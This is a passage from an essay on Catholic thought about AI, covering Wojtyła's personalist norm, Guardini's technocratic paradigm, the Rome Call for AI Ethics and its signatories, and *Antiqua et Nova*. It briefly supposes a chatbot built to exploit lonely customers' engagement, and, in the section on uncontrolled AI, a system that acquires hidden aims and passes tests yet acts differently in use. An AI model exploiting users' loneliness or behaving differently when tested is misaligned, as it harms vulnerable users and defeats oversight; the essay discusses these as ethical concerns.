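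Wojtyła's main target was utilitarianism, which he understood as the pursuit of the greatest pleasure with the least pain. Two lovers who use each other for pleasure may both be content, but he argued that their harmony lasts only while their pleasures coincide and that each remains an instrument for the other. He thought they could avoid this through a common good that both know and choose, since people who pursue the same end together no longer merely use each other. He applied this to employers and workers as well as to couples. Because his account of the person requires a common good from the start, it is less open than Mounier's to De Koninck's charge.

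Wojtyła's norm condemns some arrangements that make everybody happy. For example, a company that earns money by the hour might design a chatbot to keep lonely customers talking for as long as possible, and the customers might enjoy the conversations. A utilitarian of the kind Wojtyła had in mind could find little wrong with this, but Wojtyła would object that the company is using the customers' loneliness.

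Wojtyła's philosophical sources were mainly Aquinas, Kant and the German phenomenologist Max Scheler, on whom he had written a thesis. He called his position Thomistic personalism in a 1961 essay. Piotr Kosicki's *Catholics on the Barricades* (2018) shows that Maritain and Mounier had readers among Polish Catholic intellectuals, so Wojtyła could also have absorbed French ideas at home, but the argument for the norm does not depend on them.

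The norm's author brought it into papal teaching when he became pope. In 1981, John Paul II called one of his arguments about work "personalist". In *Veritatis Splendor* (1993), he wrote of the primordial duty to love and respect the person as an end and never as a mere means. A year later, in the interview book *Crossing the Threshold of Hope*, he explained the norm as an attempt to put the commandment of love into philosophical language, and he found it confirmed in section 24 of *Gaudium et Spes*. His encyclical *Fides et Ratio* (1998) named Maritain among modern thinkers who had brought faith and reason together well.

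Leo XIV repeats the negative half of the norm when he attacks the view that people must earn their worth. He writes that under this view persons become a resource to exploit and are no longer seen as ends in themselves. He cites no source for the sentence. The idea could come from Wojtyła or directly from Kant, although the notes before and after it refer to John Paul II and the Council.

### Guardini and the technocratic paradigm

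The Church's criticism of technology comes from a different source. Francis introduced the "technocratic paradigm" in *Laudato Si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, and repeatedly quoted Romano Guardini while explaining it. Guardini (1885–1968) was an Italian-born priest and theologian who taught in Germany. Francis had gone to Frankfurt in 1986 to work on a doctorate about Guardini, but he never finished it.

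In *The End of the Modern World*, first published in German in 1950, Guardini argued that modern people take every increase in power for progress but have not been trained to use power well, because their sense of responsibility has not grown with their technical means. Francis added an account of how a method becomes a paradigm. In his view, scientists and engineers treat a thing as an object to understand and control. The method succeeds, so others extend it to the economy and politics, until a society can hardly imagine using its technology for any purpose except more control, and the technology also determines what people count as a solution.

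Later documents define the technocratic paradigm in slightly different ways. *Antiqua et Nova* describes it as the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. Leo XIV describes it as the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. A hospital director who distrusts the sales claims for diagnostic software but buys it anyway so that she can dismiss nurses fits the second definition but not the first. The second is better for judging what companies and governments do.

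Paul VI had already raised this worry in *Populorum Progressio*, warning that a future technocracy could do as much harm as the liberalism of the past. He put it more bluntly in a 1970 speech to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which Leo XIV quotes, saying that scientific and economic advances without moral and social progress would eventually turn against humanity.

Maritain would have accepted much of this, since he also wanted technical power to serve something higher. Mounier is harder to reconcile with it, because he thought the fear of machines was largely misplaced. Guardini also addresses a danger outside the main concern of Wojtyła's personalist norm, which is about people using other people and applies less easily where nobody intends to do so. Guardini worried that humanity would gain more power than it could govern, which could be fatal even if everyone meant well.

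### Four senses of dignity

Leo XIV took his four senses of dignity from *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration that the doctrinal office issued with Francis's approval. All four can be seen in the case of a man who is serving a life sentence for murder in a filthy, overcrowded cell and has come to believe that his life is worthless. He damaged his moral dignity by killing. The prison denies him social dignity, and his despair is a loss of existential dignity. His ontological dignity is the same as it was before the crime.

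The distinctions show why some tempting arguments fail. "He behaved like an animal, so we may treat him like one" infers a loss of ontological dignity from a loss of moral dignity, without justification. "Nobody could call that a dignified life, so ending it would not wrong him" makes the same mistake by inferring that loss from a lack of social or existential dignity. The doctrinal office relies on the distinctions when it rejects both the death penalty and euthanasia.

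They also clear up Maritain's inconsistent use of "person": the achievement is now moral dignity and the status ontological.

The declaration takes its title from John Paul II, who told a group of disabled people in Osnabrück in 1980 that human dignity is infinite. Leo XIV gives two reasons for the adjective: God's love for each person is infinite, and it is unconditional, so nothing could cancel it. "Infinite" works well as a prohibition, because it means no benefit can justify degrading a person. It is much less useful for comparing losses. If one life already has infinite worth, a thousand lives do not add up to more. To explain why a catastrophe is worse than a single killing, Catholics have to appeal to solidarity and the common good.

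### Why dignity cannot depend on abilities

The Vatican bases human dignity on creation in the image of God, and holds that it remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious person or an old person who is suffering. Equal dignity cannot rest on ability, because abilities come in degrees and people gain and lose them. If worth depended on ability, a gifted adult would have more of it than a child, and someone under anaesthetic would have none until she woke up. In *Centesimus Annus* (1991), John Paul II had already made the same point about rights, writing that some do not correspond to any work a person does.

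The Catholic tradition usually defines persons by reason, which makes it hard to explain why someone who cannot reason has the same dignity as someone who can. The Roman philosopher Boethius called a person an individual substance of a rational nature, and Aquinas adopted the definition. John XXIII based his list of rights on the fact that human beings have intelligence and free will. *Antiqua et Nova* quotes Augustine's view that human beings bear God's image in their reason, the faculty that makes them superior to animals.

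In the first part of its answer, the doctrinal office widens the word "rational" to cover loving, choosing and desiring as well as understanding, along with the bodily functions connected with them. This wider definition covers a woman with severe dementia who can no longer follow an argument but still loves her daughter, but not a patient who will never regain consciousness, because he cannot love or choose either.

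For him, the answer depends entirely on its second part. The capacity for reason belongs to human nature, whether or not a particular human being can exercise it. On this view, an unconscious patient is a rational being who cannot use his reason, just as a blind man belongs to a kind of creature that sees, though he cannot. A stone is not blind, because sight is not part of its nature. The argument is consistent, and it explains why blindness is a misfortune for a man.

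Philosophers such as Peter Singer have objected that grounding dignity in a rational nature moves too quickly from the species to the individual. Even if most human beings can reason, they see no grounds for saying that this ability gives worth to a human who never could, when an intelligent animal's actual abilities give it no such worth. A Thomist will answer that a nature is something real in each individual and not a fact about the average, but someone who does not accept natures of this kind has little reason to be persuaded. Believers have a simpler reply, which Leo XIV puts first, that God willed, created and loves this particular human being. But this reply makes no use of reason, which is a problem for the Church because the doctrinal office maintains in *Dignitas Infinita* that reason can fully recognise human dignity on its own.

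If dignity comes from a nature that God created and not from performance, no machine can acquire it through performance, however well it learns to reason.

### What the notes of the AI documents contain

None of the 224 notes in Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* mentions Maritain or Mounier. At least 208 of the 215 notes in *Antiqua et Nova* do not mention either man.

Vatican documents cite modern writers freely. Leo XIV cites Guardini, Hannah Arendt, Viktor Frankl and Tolkien. He also cites Giorgio La Pira, a mayor of Florence who had read Maritain closely, but for a 1962 speech about the Council. *Antiqua et Nova* cites Heidegger, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and Edith Stein on empathy. It also cites several French authors: Pascal, the poet Paul Claudel and the novelist Georges Bernanos. In 1944 Bernanos warned about people who grow up wanting only what machines can give, a view of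 machines opposed to Mounier's.

*Antiqua et Nova*'s closest link to Mounier's circle is Nicholas Berdyaev, a Russian philosopher in exile near Paris who wrote for the first issue of *Esprit*. Near the end of the note, the two dicasteries quote him as saying that it is unworthy of human beings to shift their responsibility onto a machine.

There is also a stronger, indirect link. In section 13 of *Dignitas Infinita*, the doctrinal office credits twentieth-century personalism with extending Christian thought about the subject to relations between persons. A footnote there lists Maritain and Mounier among the great Christian thinkers who developed a vision of the person that is still relevant today. *Antiqua et Nova*, the note on AI, cites that section when it discusses the call to communion with others, and so is linked to both Frenchmen through *Dignitas Infinita*. Leo XIV's encyclical has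 no equivalent link, since he cites only the declaration's opening sections, on ontological dignity and the other senses of dignity.

*Populorum Progressio* demonstrably draws on Maritain, and there is a good deal of evidence that Paul VI and John Paul II valued him. The evidence for Mounier's influence is weaker, consisting of an acknowledgement in 2024 and an earlier resemblance between his ideas and official teaching. Maritain's part in the French ancestry of that teaching is therefore real but limited, and claims about Mounier's part should be cautious.

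### Other ancestors, and the historians' case

Thomism is the most likely source of the general framework of natures, natural law and the common good, but it cannot be the whole source of the present teaching on dignity. Aquinas wrote that a man who sins falls away from human dignity, so that killing him may be good, as killing a beast may be. De Koninck took his remark about bad men and beasts from the same discussion. In 2018 Francis changed the Catechism to call the death penalty inadmissible because it attacks the person's inviolability and dignity. On this question the Church has sided with the personalists against a text of Aquinas, though Maritain considered himself Aquinas's follower.

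Wojtyła is the most likely source of the rule against using persons and of the prominence of section 24 in later teaching, and Guardini of the criticism of technical power. These influences overlap, since Maritain was a Thomist, Wojtyła called himself one with qualifications, and Francis read Guardini while also quoting Paul VI. Anyone who derives the Church's view of AI from a single school has to ignore some of the sources cited in the notes.

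Samuel Moyn (2015), in *Christian Human Rights*, gives a less flattering account of personalism as a whole. He argues that Catholics took up the "human person" in the late 1930s as an alternative to both communism and the liberal individual, and that the idea was compatible with quite conservative politics. Pius XI used the language against totalitarian states in 1937, and Pius XII made the dignity of the person a theme of his Christmas broadcast in 1942. Maritain became a theorist of human rights only during the war. After the war, Moyn argues, Christian Democrats in western Europe used human rights to defend religion, family and a conservative social order against the left.

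Some of Moyn's argument fits the documents well. Maritain embraced rights late, and Mounier's personalism gave him no clear reason to break with Vichy at once. But the argument is stronger for western Europe than for the Universal Declaration, whose drafters included the Chinese philosopher Peng Chun Chang, delegates from Latin America, and Cassin, a secular Jew. The history of an idea also cannot show that the idea is false. It would still be true that the state does not own its citizens even if conservatives had self-interested reasons to say so.

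Moyn's account most undermines the tidy history that popes tend to tell. Leo XIV describes the growth of social doctrine as harmonious, if not always linear, with changes of perspective that never broke with what came before. But in his own notes on slavery, he concedes that fifteenth-century popes let political needs override the Gospel, and he records that as late as 1866 the Holy Office, the forerunner of today's doctrinal office, still distinguished moral from immoral aspects of slavery without fully condemning it. Catholics already believed then that enslaved people bore the image of God. The Church took centuries to work out what this belief required of slaveholders, and it has had only a few years to consider its implications for people who build AI.

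## The Rome Call for AI Ethics and its signatories, 2020 to 2024

The Vatican first presented its teaching on dignity to the people who build AI in the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a document of a few pages that it invited them to sign. The Rome Call contains no theology and sets no penalties. Several large technology companies and leaders from eleven religions have since signed it.

### How two companies came to the Vatican

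The Pontifical Academy for Life has traditionally dealt with abortion, euthanasia and stem cells. It took up technology in 2017, devoted its 2019 assembly to robots and chose AI for 2020. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then its president, explained the change at a press conference three days before the Rome Call was signed (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly*, 2020). Francis had asked the Academy to think of human life as the life of every person and of the whole human family, and Paglia thought digital technology now affected all of it.

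Accounts differ on who approached whom, though they could all be true. Paglia said at the press conference that "those directly concerned" had invited the Academy to deal with the subject. He also traced the partnership to his friendships with technology executives, according to The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020). Fudzilla's *Slap-happy Pope to bless AI policy* (2020) reports that John Kelly, IBM's executive vice president, credited worries about AI that Francis had raised more than a year earlier. A working group from several disciplines, coordinated by the Academy, drafted the principles, according to Catholic Focus.

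The signing on 28 February 2020 followed a two-day workshop on "the 'good' algorithm". Paglia signed for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, Kelly for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the Food and Agriculture Organization and innovation minister Paola Pisano for the Italian government. Some reports also listed David Sassoli, president of the European Parliament, as a signatory, but the organisers' press release, *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (Rome Call, 2022), mentions him only as attending. Francis was ill, so Paglia read his speech.

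Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology at the Gregorian University in Rome, made the argument for algorethics. At the press conference, he began by noting that the best-performing algorithms tend to be the ones people understand least. A bank may know that its software predicts defaults well without knowing why it turned down a particular customer. Benanti said that people choose between good and evil, while a machine chooses by the numerical values of data. If machines are to help decide who gets a loan or a treatment, he argued, someone has to express moral values in numbers that machines can process.

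Others used "algorethics" more loosely. Francis (2020), in *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, described it as a new discipline in which people from many fields would review how technology enters human relationships. He hoped it would bring the principles of social doctrine into digital technology. The Call uses the word for both "ethics by design" and the ethical use of AI under six principles. These undertakings are different enough that a company that adopts a checklist can say it practises algorethics in the Call's sense without having attempted what Benanti described.

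Benanti's own version is the most ambitious and the easiest to doubt. An engineer can give fairness a weight of 0.3 in a formula, but somebody has to choose that weight, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether they chose well. Benanti seems to have seen this. In 2023 he said that the human being remains the true expert on values in dealings between people and machines, according to FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023).

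### What the signatories put their names to

The full text of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has an introduction and three parts. In the part on ethics, the signatories want technology to include every human being, to serve the good of humanity and of each person, and to care for the planet. They also say that people must know when they are dealing with a machine, and that nobody may use AI to exploit others, especially the vulnerable. The part on education covers school curricula, lifelong learning and help for people with disabilities. It also calls for elderly people to still be able to use services offline, a practical demand that many such statements lack.

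The part on rights comes closest to policy. The signatories encourage new regulation, especially of technologies that pose a greater risk to human rights, such as facial recognition. They also propose considering a "duty of explanation" that would cover an algorithm's criteria, purpose and objectives. The six principles come at the end, each in a sentence or less, with no instructions for developers. The last column here is therefore a reasonable reading of the principles, not part of the text.

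| Principle | Wording of 2020, in brief | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must be explainable "in principle" | Be able to find out why the system gave a particular result |
| Inclusion | Everyone's needs count, so that all can benefit and develop | Find out before designing the system whom it will affect, and consult them |
| Responsibility | Designers and deployers act responsibly and transparently | Name the people who answer for each decision |
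| Impartiality | No creating bias or acting on it | Compare results across groups and correct unjustified differences |
| Reliability | Systems work reliably | Set a limit for errors and test under real conditions |
| Security and privacy | Systems work securely and respect users' privacy | Guard against intruders and collect no more data than the task needs |

The Call uses the word "dignity" four times. Three of these uses take their idea or wording from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, beginning with the "inherent dignity" of every member of the human family. The fourth is in the principle of impartiality, which treats avoiding bias as a way of protecting dignity. "Inherent" means much the same as "ontological" does in Catholic documents. But the Call also repeats the Declaration's statement that human beings have reason and conscience, a few paragraphs after describing machines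 that "behave like rational actors but are in no way human". If machines can at least imitate reason, something other than reason has to explain why people have dignity and machines do not, and the Call contains no such explanation.

This was the concession needed to get the signatures. The Call works like the agreement on human rights that Maritain described, in which nobody asks the others why they agree. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, praised it for not taking the viewpoint of any one religion. Andrea Ciucci, a priest on the Academy's staff, said that if religions sat down to discuss theology, "we will never get out of it alive", but that they could all sit down together to do something for humanity. Both remarks appear in Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024).

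In AI and Faith's critique *AI and Ethics*, the research director of the organisation's think tank, who is Jewish, regrets that a Vatican text never mentions God or scripture. The director suggests drawing on the law in Deuteronomy that anyone who builds a house must put a parapet round the roof so that nobody falls off. Rabbis have derived from it a general duty to build protection into new things. This would have given the Call a plain duty to avoid harm, which is not among its principles.

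### A filter for job applicants

On the day of the signing, Reuters (2020) mentioned large companies' use of AI to vet job applicants as an example of what was at stake. Suppose a firm has 40 places in a call centre and 4,000 applicants. It buys software trained on past employees' records to predict who will stay for two years, and its recruiters read only the 200 highest-scoring applications. One applicant spent three years away from paid work looking after her mother. The software lowers her score because of the gap, and no recruiter reads her application.

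The Call settles some of this. The signatories want algorithms to be able to give individuals information about the logic behind a decision, so the firm should be able to tell her that the gap counted against her. It should also tell her that the software was predicting how long she would stay rather than how well she would do the job. The supplier may not let the software penalise applicants for their sex or religion. Those who design a system and those who deploy it are both responsible, so neither company can simply blame the other.

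The Rome Call is less clear about what would count as an explanation. Kahn (2020) notes in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* that the drafters did not specify whether a system has to be explainable to its creators, its users or the people it affects. A table of statistical weights might satisfy the supplier's engineers but explain nothing to an applicant the system has assessed. The short version of the principles on the Rome Call for AI Ethics website now calls for AI systems to be "understandable to all", a far stricter standard that much of the best-performing software would probably fail. Kahn also reports a concern that a strict rule would delay useful systems in medicine.

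Impartiality is harder still to apply. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 60 of the men but only 40 of the women would stay for two years, mainly because the late shift clashes with caring for a family. A filter that predicted perfectly would choose 60 men and 40 women. If the firm insisted on 50 of each, it would turn away ten men who would have stayed and take ten women who would leave. Either policy could be called impartial, and nothing in the Call helps the firm choose between them. The principle of inclusion is more useful here. It includes offering everyone the best conditions in which to develop, which suggests changing the shift before debating the filter.

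The principle of reliability adds very little. AI and Faith's critic calls it circular because it amounts to saying that reliable systems work reliably. The filter could reject every former carer for the same reason and still be reliable in one ordinary sense of the word. The privacy principle rules out leaving her application on an open server, but it doesn't specify whether the firm may also look through her social media posts.

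The most serious omission is that she has nowhere to appeal. The same critic points out that the European Commission's expert group on AI had included redress in its guidelines for trustworthy AI. The Rome Call includes neither redress nor a requirement that a person make the final decision. Francis was stricter than the text he was promoting. In January 2023 he told religious leaders that nobody should entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm (L'Osservatore Romano, *The life and future of a human being must not be left*, 2023). He was thinking of asylum seekers. A job in a call centre may be a lesser matter, but it might well decide this applicant's future. Mounier would have objected that nobody asked her about the gap, which the Call's six principles do not require a firm to do.

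### From Rome to Hiroshima

In April 2021 Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation to support the Academy's work on technology, with Paglia as president and Benanti as scientific director. The foundation became the Call's main promoter. By the start of 2023 about two dozen more institutions, companies and organisations had endorsed the Call, according to Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023).

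Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weisz, a member of Israel's Chief Rabbinate Council, signed it, and so did the secretary general of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah. Weisz based human dignity on a "divine spark" and on creation in God's image. Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, the forum's president, spoke in a video message of Islam's encouragement of learning and of the duty to prevent harm. In a joint statement, the participants went further than the Call, describing voluntary regulation as "insufficient for the pace and scale of technological progress" and asking for international rules.

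The next large company to sign was Cisco, a networking equipment maker. Its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed on 24 April 2024 and met Francis privately, Newsday (2024) reports. Justin Welby, the Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Church of England on 30 April, according to Light of Truth.

Paglia had planned to bring in the religions of Asia at a ceremony in Japan in July 2023, but it took place a year later, in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024. Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders were among those who signed in the Peace Memorial Park, and the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counts eleven religions and sixteen new signatories. The organisers claimed that the Call now represented most people, because 85% of the world's population identifies with a religion. This inference is weak, because a religious leader's signature does not mean that the religion's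 followers endorse the Call's six principles, and many may never have heard of them.

Two further texts came out of Hiroshima. Benanti was to present an addendum on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and sound, and the organisers announced beforehand that it would become an integral part of the Call. Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* applies the six principles to machine-made content. It calls for users to be able to recognise such content at once, and for standards for tracing where an image or a recording came from. These are sensible answers to forgery. But under transparency, the addendum requires only that output be recognisable, not that anyone explain how a system produced it, although generative models are among the hardest systems to explain.

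The other text, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal*, is about war. The religious leaders express grave concern about weapons that attack without human judgement and about the danger that governments will leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. Unlike the Call, the *Hiroshima Appeal* gives a religious reason for its position, the Golden Rule.

The chipmaker Qualcomm signed the Rome Call in June 2025, and the business software company Salesforce signed in October. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the global technology leaders that had already signed. The list does not include Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models are among those that matter most. Smaller bodies have also joined, such as the Roya Institute (2026), which works on human rights.

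The Call has become the centre of a network for dialogue and teaching, but no one uses it as a standard for inspecting companies' products. The foundation has a three-year agreement with the UN's University for Peace, and Rome Call's *Peace and AI* (2026) announces a master's programme on peace, AI and ethics. On 16 November 2026 the Academy signed a memorandum with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, according to the Rome Call website. Interreligious groups still use the Call's principles as a starting point, as in the dialogue materials in Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026).

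### The charge of ethics-washing

The Next Web accused the Call of "ethics-washing" within three days of the signing. Critics use the term for ethical promises that companies make to improve their reputation and keep regulators away. The article observed that the Call's principles were already common in the companies' own programmes. Microsoft is the clearest case, because the list Smith signed in Rome in 2020 was nearly the same as the six principles for AI that the company had published in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

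Kahn asked what the companies would refuse to do. Kelly had told the audience in Rome that IBM did not sell its technology to just anyone who would pay, and Microsoft had promised never to sell facial recognition for government surveillance. But neither company had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud services. Microsoft had recently won a large Pentagon computing contract, which the US government later cancelled, and Kahn doubted that targeted killing by drone would be consistent with the Vatican's principles.

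The wording of the pledge supports the critics. In the 2020 text, the sponsors only "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics, which they define by the six principles. The text requires no audits or reporting and sets no penalty for a company that ignores the principles, though the company's reputation might suffer. Yet FAO's account of the 2023 ceremony describes the Call as binding its signatories to comply, and the website describes them as committing to "follow and comply".

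There is little evidence that signing changed what companies do. On the first anniversary, IBM's research director, Dario Gil, listed a central governance framework, risk assessments, training and free software tools as IBM's work on AI ethics, but did not claim that the Call had caused them, in remarks published by FAO. Microsoft said that its ethics committee had cost it significant sales, but gave no details. The nearest thing to a visible change on a subject the Call mentions came in June 2020, less than four months after the signing, when IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. IBM made that decision in the weeks after the murder of George Floyd, citing racial justice and police reform. When Cisco signed, Paglia himself spoke of an "already present corporate commitment", in the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024).

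The promoters had expected the criticism. Paglia said before the signing that the Academy was going part of the way with the companies "without naivety" and was not sponsoring any of them. He called the signature a beginning and expected signatories to accept costs in how they developed and distributed their products. In the speech Paglia read out at the signing, Francis conceded the critics' main point that it was not enough to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers. He wanted "intermediate social bodies" that would give users and educators a voice. This proposal follows the principle of subsidiarity, but the Call creates no such body.

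The companies very likely gained some moral credit in Rome and gave up little in return, but the charge that they also escaped regulation is much less certain. The signatories asked for regulation in the Call, the religious leaders demanded it more firmly in 2023, and the European Union adopted its AI Act the following year. Companies that welcome rules in general may still work to weaken particular ones, but nobody has shown that the Call helped them do it.

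In 2020 The Next Web, a critic of the Rome Call, called for practical mechanisms and independent oversight. Leo XIV, who had made law and oversight a theme of his encyclical, asked guests of the Pontifical Academy for Life for much the same in October 2026. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he told them that many of the ethical principles were already known, but that institutions able to put them into practice were missing.

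### What the Call contains on severe or uncontrolled AI

The 2020 Rome Call contains nothing about AI causing mass death or escaping human control, and it does not mention superintelligence, autonomous weapons or engineered diseases. It warns against technologies that gradually replace human beings, but the surrounding sentences concern technology in society, not a struggle for control. It also asks for "robust digital security measures" so that AI can help maintain international peace, but does not describe any attack.

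The idea had come up at the press conference three days earlier, when Paglia said that humanity had become able to destroy itself, first by nuclear explosion, then by ecological disaster and now by an "explosion of intelligence". He did not explain the phrase, which researchers use for AI that improves itself faster and faster. Benanti, speaking after him, said that AI "will not lead to the apocalypse" but might end the middle class. The text matched Benanti's view at the time, which was common in 2020, when most public argument about AI concerned bias, privacy and jobs. He later took superintelligence more seriously.

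Participants in the later ceremonies gave warnings but added no new principles to the Call. In 2023 Weisz told the story of the golem, a clay giant of Jewish legend that a community made for its own defence and that then "ran amok". He said that every golem story ends with people having to destroy or dismantle the creature. The religious leaders at Hiroshima explicitly warned of catastrophe from nuclear weapons, but in the separate appeal. The addendum, which is part of the Call, asks for reliable and robust systems but does not address how to stop one.

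A developer could stretch the principles to cover loss of control. The "duty of explanation" is the most promising because it extends to the objectives of "algorithmic agents". The hiring filter's objective is easy to explain because the firm chose it. An advanced system, however, may acquire aims in training that its developers did not choose and cannot directly observe. A serious duty to explain objectives would require them to identify those aims before release. But the signatories proposed the duty so that individuals could understand decisions about themselves, and they only asked people to consider it.

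The Call's principle of reliability is harder to extend in this way, because developers judge reliability by how a system has performed, and a system could pass all their tests and still act differently in use. The Call also does not require anyone to test for dangerous abilities, keep a means of shutting a system down, or refrain from building one. Christian and Jewish leaders who met in Rome in October 2025 addressed part of this gap in their own declaration, which urged that AI stay under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

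## Antiqua et Nova on human and artificial intelligence, January 2025

The Rome Call describes machines that behave like rational actors but does not explain what they lack. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture tried to explain this in *Antiqua et Nova*, which they issued on the feast of Thomas Aquinas. The note is mainly for the parents, teachers, pastors and bishops who pass on the faith, and about a quarter of its 117 paragraphs are on the nature of intelligence.

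### The argument step by step

The two dicasteries do not number their steps, but their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People call AI intelligent because it performs tasks that would take intelligence in a human being.
2. In a human being, intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, who can grasp truth as well as reason towards it.
3. Human beings exercise this faculty through a living body with a history of its own.
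4. They exercise it with other people and through them, and its highest relation is to God.
5. It is open to truth and goodness, including truths that are of no practical use.
6. AI systems compute with data, and have no living body, no real relationships and no openness of this kind.
7. "Intelligence" therefore means one thing when people apply it to a human being and another when they apply it to AI.
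8. AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it.

The first step describes how AI researchers have talked since the field began. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched it, wanted machines to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Alan Turing's test is also based on behaviour, since a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human. The dicasteries accept "artificial intelligence" as a technical term but reject the inference that anything able to do an intelligent person's work must have a mind like that person's.

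The Jesuit theologian Dariusz Kowalczyk (2025), in *Humans and AI*, thinks the uses of "intelligence" for humans and for AI are connected by analogy, with real similarities and possibly much greater differences. People use "healthy" in a similar way when they call a breakfast healthy because it helps to keep them healthy, whereas the two meanings of "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank" are unrelated. Analogy seems the best reading of the note, because the dicasteries grant that AI can imitate some of what human minds produce.

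### What Aquinas contributes

The second step comes from Aquinas, who distinguished intellect from reason. Intellect is the inward grasp of a truth, and reason is the process of inquiring and arguing. They are two ways the same power works. Suppose a student is reading Euclid's proof that the prime numbers never run out. She checks each line and finds no mistake, but still doesn't understand why the theorem is true. Then she sees that multiplying any list of primes together and adding one gives a number that no prime on the list divides. She uses reason to follow the lines and intellect to grasp why the conclusion has to be true.

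*Antiqua et Nova* allows that machines "think" only in the sense of calculating. It gives little explanation of why they could not also understand, and it leaves out a relevant argument from Aquinas. He argued that someone who understands what a triangle is understands something true of every triangle, whatever its size. But a drawing of a triangle, like any other arrangement of matter, is one particular thing. Aquinas concluded that no bodily organ could do the understanding, so the intellect must be immaterial. If he was right, a computer cannot understand anything, because it is entirely material.

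The argument is serious but disputed. One objection is that the printed word "triangle" is a particular patch of ink, yet it stands for all triangles. Thomists reply that ink has a meaning only because readers give it one. Their critics can answer that a brain is also an arrangement of matter, and that nobody has shown why some other arrangement could not do what brains do. Chatbots also pose a problem for those Thomists who treat the use of general terms in sentences as the clearest sign of an immaterial intellect. Since chatbots produce such sentences, these Thomists have to show that chatbots do not mean anything by them.

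The dicasteries also take their account of the body from the Thomist tradition. Spirit and matter form a single nature in a human being, rather than two natures joined together. People therefore learn to understand things by growing up, falling ill, making peace after a quarrel or watching a sunset, while AI learns from records of what others have lived through. Giving an AI system cameras and a robot's limbs would not give it this kind of understanding, because it would still be software running on hardware.

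But AI's lack of a body cannot prove that it has no intelligence at all. Aquinas believed that angels understand without bodies, and better than human beings do. By his principles, embodiment distinguishes human intelligence from other kinds, so the claim that machines understand nothing must rest on the immateriality of the intellect.

### What personalism contributes

The argument about relationships rests mainly on personalism. Antiqua et Nova says that people learn with and through others, and that intelligence finds its fullest expression in dialogue, collaboration and solidarity. Mounier's example of the infant who discovers itself through other people would illustrate this well. The note applies the idea to empathy, which it describes as recognising another person as unique and understanding what that person is living through, while remaining distinct from them. AI can simulate an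 empathetic response, but the note denies that it can have empathy. Thomas Banchoff, a Georgetown professor writing in Commonweal (2025), finds the note convincing overall but thinks it far from certain that this claim will hold.

An account of relationships shows what people would miss if they took reasoning to be the whole of intelligence. For example, few examinations measure the intelligence of a friend who knows the right thing to say at a funeral. Such an account does not prove, however, that a machine cannot reason or understand.

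In a 2025 commentary on the Vatican note, the Viennese social ethicist Alexander Filipović objects that it draws too clean a line between people and technology. He argues that people never approach the truth without tools, and that if truth is a matter of relationships, relationships with machines may help people find it. He is right about how people come to know things. Astronomers discovered Jupiter's moons through a telescope, and the telescope changed how they saw their own place in the universe. But it was the astronomers who knew about the moons, so Filipović's point does not show that a tool can know anything. It does give the Church a reason to think harder about which tools people should live with.

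Antiqua et Nova draws on both traditions in its discussion of truth. It quotes Aristotle's remark that all people by nature desire to know, and John Paul II on the human habit of asking why things are as they are. It uses Bernanos's warning about growing up with machines to describe a "digital reductionism" in which whatever cannot be computed is forgotten.

A critic writing for AI and Faith finds the comparison unfair because many people have a troubled relationship with the truth. The dicasteries can answer that they are describing a capacity, which people exercise well or badly. Even a liar has to know the truth to hide it. But a comparison of capacities should also consider what AI could become, while several of the note's contrasts are explicitly with "current" systems.

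The last step, from two meanings of "intelligence" to calling AI a "product", adds less than it seems to. Children are in a sense the product of their parents, and they are also a form of human intelligence. A Thomist distinguishes the two cases by saying that parents beget a being with its own nature, while engineers arrange parts for purposes they choose. So the conclusion already assumes that AI is an artefact with no mind. The word "product" is still useful in practice because it leads people to ask about the producers.

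### Who answers for what a machine does

On responsibility, *Antiqua et Nova* argues that only a human being, not a machine, can be a moral agent, one who makes free decisions, accepts the consequences and can listen to the voice of conscience. It quotes Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding. A satnav, for example, chooses between two roads by comparing travel times, but a driver can decide to turn back and help a stranded motorist, which no such comparison would suggest.

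*Antiqua et Nova* holds that human decision-makers keep ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and that someone must be accountable at each stage. This duty begins with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system and extends to those who use it. The document also says the law should hold companies and other legal entities accountable.

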